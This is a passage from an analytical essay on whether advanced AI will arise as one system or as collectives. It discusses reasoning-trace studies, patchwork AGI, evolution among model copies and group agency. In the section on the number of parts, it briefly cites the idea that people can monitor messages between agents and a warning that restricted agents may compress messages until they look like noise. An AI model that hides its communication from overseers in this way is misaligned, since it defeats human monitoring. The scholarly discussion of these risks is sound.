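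d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, are more sceptical. They examined over a million traces from three fairly small models that worked on crosswords, mathematics and sliding-block puzzles, and looked for places where a model dropped one strategy for another. Only about 6.3% of traces contained such a change, and those traces were usually less accurate than the rest. This doesn't prove that changing strategy does harm, because a model may do it mainly when it is stuck. When the experimenters themselves told a model to reconsider answers it was unsure about, its accuracy on a set of mathematical problems rose by 8.4 points. A change of strategy is also a much narrower category than a question or a disagreement, so the two studies don't directly conflict. But a model that writes "wait" in the middle of its working hasn't necessarily had an insight.

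The words in a reasoning trace may not matter much. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes research from New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of readable steps. So a trace that looks like a conversation is weak evidence that anything like a conversation produced the answer. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion.

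### From inner dialogue to a society

Evans and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the study of reasoning traces, make the inner dialogue part of a larger argument with four premises.

1. Past leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation, such as those that language, writing and bureaucracy made possible, and not from better individual brains. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounting system did for the economy, and the system as a whole was more capable than he was.
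2. Language models learn from the written record of human social life.
3. When training rewards a model only for correct answers, it develops inner debates. Good reasoning is therefore a social process, even within one mind.
4. AI agents can now copy themselves, divide up a task and combine the results, and people can join them in mixed teams.

They conclude that the next leap will come from societies of people and machines, and that intelligence will grow more like a city than like a single mind. They would put more policy effort into institutions in which AI systems check one another, because rules meant to prevent one all-powerful AI may target something that will never exist. For example, a labour department's AI might audit companies' hiring software.

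The first premise supports the conclusion only if the reasons past leaps were social still apply. Machines don't share the human limits that made cooperation necessary, at least not in the same form. The premise itself is also doubtful. One of Evans and colleagues' examples is that primates' intelligence grew with the size of their groups. Social life may have caused that growth, as it did in the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, but the growth was in the brains of individual animals.

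The step from inner dialogue to society is even weaker. All the voices in a trace come from one set of weights and share one reward. If the final answer is wrong, training adjusts the weights that produced every voice, including any that was right. No voice can learn something the others don't know, leave the discussion or join another one. A voice also can't pursue its own aims, which Lee and colleagues require of a society's members.

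Members of a real society can also tell one another things the others don't know. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) argues that models with the same weights can't fill their shared gaps by debating, and need questions or evidence from outside. It adds that in such debates, a correct answer often stays the same while the reasons given for it drift from the evidence towards whatever the group agrees on. This limit applies to closed discussions, and a single network can still improve with outside feedback. AlphaGo Zero used one network to play both sides, and the rules of Go determined who had won.

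A network's inner dialogue may support the view that the unit of machine intelligence is a single system. If one network can produce both sides of an argument, a second network is less necessary to provide disagreement. The network is still one system even though it probably learned to argue from human writing.

### Forecasts of a collective AGI

Some researchers have more practical reasons for expecting general intelligence to belong to a group. In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), Ngo argues that a developer who had trained one AGI would have strong incentives to run many copies and let them share what they learned. The collective could then do far more than any single member. He compares this with human history, where chimpanzees lost out to millions of people with a shared culture, not to one clever person.

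Each member of Ngo's collective is already generally intelligent, so his essay is mostly about what would follow the first AGI. He also sees an advantage in a single system, because parts that have developed together fit one another closely. This is why he thinks one person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together. Groups have the advantage that they can reorganise themselves, since people find it much easier to change how they cooperate than how their brains work.

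In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues make the bolder claim that a group of agents may become general before any member does. They define AGI as a general-purpose system that can do any task people routinely do. In their "patchwork" scenario, no single agent can do all these tasks, but the group can. To write a financial report, for example, one agent could find the news and company filings, a second could extract the figures, and a third could run the calculations. A coordinating agent would assign the work and combine the results.

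There might be no clear moment when such a group becomes an AGI. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, in enough different fields to count as general. The change could come suddenly if somebody introduced a much better way of assigning tasks. Tomašev and colleagues would still call the group a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if its agents set the goals but hired people for narrow jobs.

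Their main argument is about cost. Suppose a cheap model costs a tenth as much per task as the leading model and can handle nine tasks in ten. A business that sends the cheap model those nine and the leading model the tenth pays

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19,

or 19% of what it would pay to use the leading model for everything. This is a good reason to expect many models to remain in use. But it gives no reason to expect a group to become general first, since in this example the leading model can do every task by itself.

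Tomašev and colleagues' evidence that single systems fall short is also already dated. They note that most models could handle software tasks only up to about three hours long, but the best systems have since far exceeded that limit. The agents in their financial example differ mainly in their tools, and a developer could give all the tools to one agent. They also count it as an advantage that agents may be copies of one model, because copies are less likely to have conflicting aims, but this similarity also makes them less likely to have the complementary skills that a patchwork depends on. The scenario is more plausible where agents differ in ways that nobody can easily copy, such as access to private data or a laboratory.

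### Whether the number of parts matters

In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky objects that it makes little practical difference whether one imagines "a hundred agents or a single agency" if the whole pursues a goal coherently, because anyone in its way will face the same consequences.

That is right about a system that is already coherent, but the number of parts affects whether a system becomes coherent and what people can do about it if it does. Ngo notes that members of a group have to communicate through messages, which people may be able to read or restrict. A group may also be harder to retrain, because an agent that starts to learn a new skill can get in the others' way, and the resulting fall in reward teaches it to stop.

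In a comment on *AGIs as collectives*, Donald Hobson doubts that there is a sharp boundary between one AI and many, but suggests a test, which is to cut every cable between two sets of computers and see whether each side still pursues goals. By this test, copies of a model in two data centres are two systems, while a network spread over many chips that stops working when they lose contact is one. Hobson also warns that restricting messages between agents could backfire, because agents that can send very little will compress their messages until they look like noise to anyone else.

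### Whether copies can evolve

Another objection is that identical copies aren't a population in the sense that evolution requires. According to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, the members of such a population must differ, their offspring must resemble them, and some must leave more offspring than others. In the clearest cases, inheritance is reliable, variation is plentiful, small changes have small effects, and success depends on the members' own traits rather than luck or location.

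Exact copies of a model have perfect inheritance, so there are no inherited differences between them for selection to act on. If one data centre runs more copies than another, the reason is probably that it has more chips. A thousand copies of a model are therefore more like printed copies of one book than a population of animals with inherited variation.

Discussion can make copies even more alike. In an experiment in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), copies of a small reasoning model debated 724 difficult exam questions. The correlation between their answers was about 0.91 before the debate and reached 0.983 with five debaters. A standard formula converts a correlation *r* among *n* members into an equivalent number of independent ones:

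effective number = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*].

By this formula, the five copies were worth 1.08 independent debaters before they talked and 1.01 afterwards. Exam questions exaggerate the problem, because skilled debaters should agree when there is one right answer. Answers might vary more in open-ended work. Still, the result fits the earlier point that closely correlated copies add much less in Henrich's formula than the same number of independent systems would.

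Those who expect progress to come from populations can reply that the things that evolve need not be models. In AlphaEvolve, programs evolve while the language model that edits them stays the same. The programs fit Godfrey-Smith's description quite closely, except that a small edit can break a program completely.

This reply succeeds, but it is largely compatible with the individual view, since one model with a store of programs could run the whole process. Models from rival companies are a more promising population. They differ in training and design, they acquire features from one another through distillation and published methods, and customers help decide which ones developers build on. However, people still do much of the selecting.

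### Whether a civilisation can have goals

Anyone who treats civilisation as a mind also has to explain what it is trying to do. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, whom Tomašev and colleagues cite, argue that some groups really are agents, with beliefs and aims of their own. A version of a puzzle they discuss shows why a group needs organisation to be an agent. Suppose three AI agents have agreed to release a program only if it is both fast and safe.

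| | Is it fast? | Is it safe? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the group contradicts itself if it votes on each question separately. One way to avoid this is to vote only on speed and safety and let those two answers determine whether to release the program. The group would then release it even though two of its three members think it shouldn't, and in that sense the decision belongs to the group and not to its members.

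Courts and companies have procedures that bind their members to a common set of conclusions, but nothing binds a civilisation's rival states, markets and scientists in this way. Chollet's statement that civilisation will create superhuman AI can therefore be true as a description of who contributes, without implying that civilisation is an agent with a plan.

Defenders of the civilisational view can answer this objection by dropping the claim about goals. Tomašev and colleagues note that a market of traders pursuing their own ends can do things no single trader could. A network of AI agents might become very capable in the same way without having goals of its own. Ngo likewise expects a collective to be less goal-directed than an equally intelligent single system, because its members may pursue different goals. He adds that competition between members could still lead the group to behave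 dangerously, much as competition between companies can make people more dangerous to chimpanzees.

### When a group becomes an individual

In the major evolutionary transitions that Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues discuss, such as the one from single cells to animals, many individuals become one. Clusters of simpler units begin to compete with one another, so natural selection favours units that help their cluster. New signals coordinate the units, and the cluster suppresses conflict among them. In an animal's body, for example, the material around the cells helps keep harmful mutations in check and remove damaged cells. Developing mammals also produce more cells than they need and keep those that form the right connections.

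For any group, we can ask whether its members can reproduce independently, whether anything stops them from competing at the group's expense, and whether whole groups compete and leave copies of themselves.

Human societies resemble a single body only partly, at most. They divide labour and punish some kinds of conflict, but people have their own children, move between societies and disobey. A team of AI agents that belongs to one company could be much closer to a body. The company decides which agents to copy, can give them all the same reward, and can delete any that cause trouble. Selection between whole teams may be missing, but a developer could add it by testing many teams and copying the best one as a unit. Agents that served their team well would then spread even if they were useless alone.

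Most of the major evolutionary transitions turned many units into one, which is a difficulty for Evans and colleagues, who cite them as a reason to expect a plural future. The human brain, too, is made of billions of cells that can't live independently. These examples are at least as good a precedent for a single mind with many parts as for a society. Cumulative culture, which Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also count as a transition, is a better precedent for Evans and colleagues because people didn't become simple parts of a larger unit. Whether AI agents become more like cells or more like people will depend partly on their developers. Shared rewards and central control over copying would make them more like cells, while separate owners and aims would make them more like people.

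### The cases compared

| Case | What learners copy | What copying loses | Where variation comes from | What selects | Beyond one learner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human culture | Language, skills, tools | Often a good deal | Luck, recombination, deliberate improvement | People choosing what and whom to copy | Yes |
| Chimpanzees with a puzzle box | One technique | Too much for most of them to learn it | Human trainers supplied the technique | The reward in the box | Perhaps, for one skill |
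| Tasmania, on Henrich's account | Toolmaking skills | More than a small population could make up for | Differences between learners' results | Learners copying the most skilled | The population lost skills |
| AlphaGo Zero | Weights | Nothing | Random noise and search | The rules of Go | One learner was enough |
| Generations of reinforcement-learning agents | Behaviour they can watch | Whatever newcomers fail to pick up | Exploration and fresh starts | Rewards, and experimenters choosing whom to show | Yes, on small tasks |
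| A language model | Patterns in human writing | Most exact wording, and skills nobody wrote down | Differences between writers, random choices in output | Accuracy of prediction, human ratings, checked answers | It knows more facts than any one person |
| Dialogue in a reasoning trace | Earlier text in the same trace | Nothing until the trace ends | Random choices | Rewards during training | It is one learner |
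| Moltbook | Posts and instruction files | Little of the text, but agents hardly changed | Different agents and human prompting | Votes, with little effect | No sign of it |
| AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine | Programs | Nothing | Changes that a language model proposes | Scoring programs and tests | Unproven |

The cases with lasting improvement all had a way to keep good versions and a fairly reliable way to tell them from bad ones. Moltbook had far more members than most of the others and stored every post accurately, but its votes didn't identify useful knowledge. Variation tends to decrease when everyone learns from the same source, as with students who can all see one promising remedy or copies of one model in a debate. All the machines also started with text, rules or scoring programs that people supplied.

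Human and machine populations differ most in how much is lost in copying, and this largely determines what a population is for. Toolmakers need many fellow learners just to preserve a difficult skill, whereas a developer only needs to back up a file. A population of machines is therefore worthwhile only if it finds things that one system wouldn't find with the same computing power. Cook and colleagues' generations of agents come closest to doing this, but only on small tasks.
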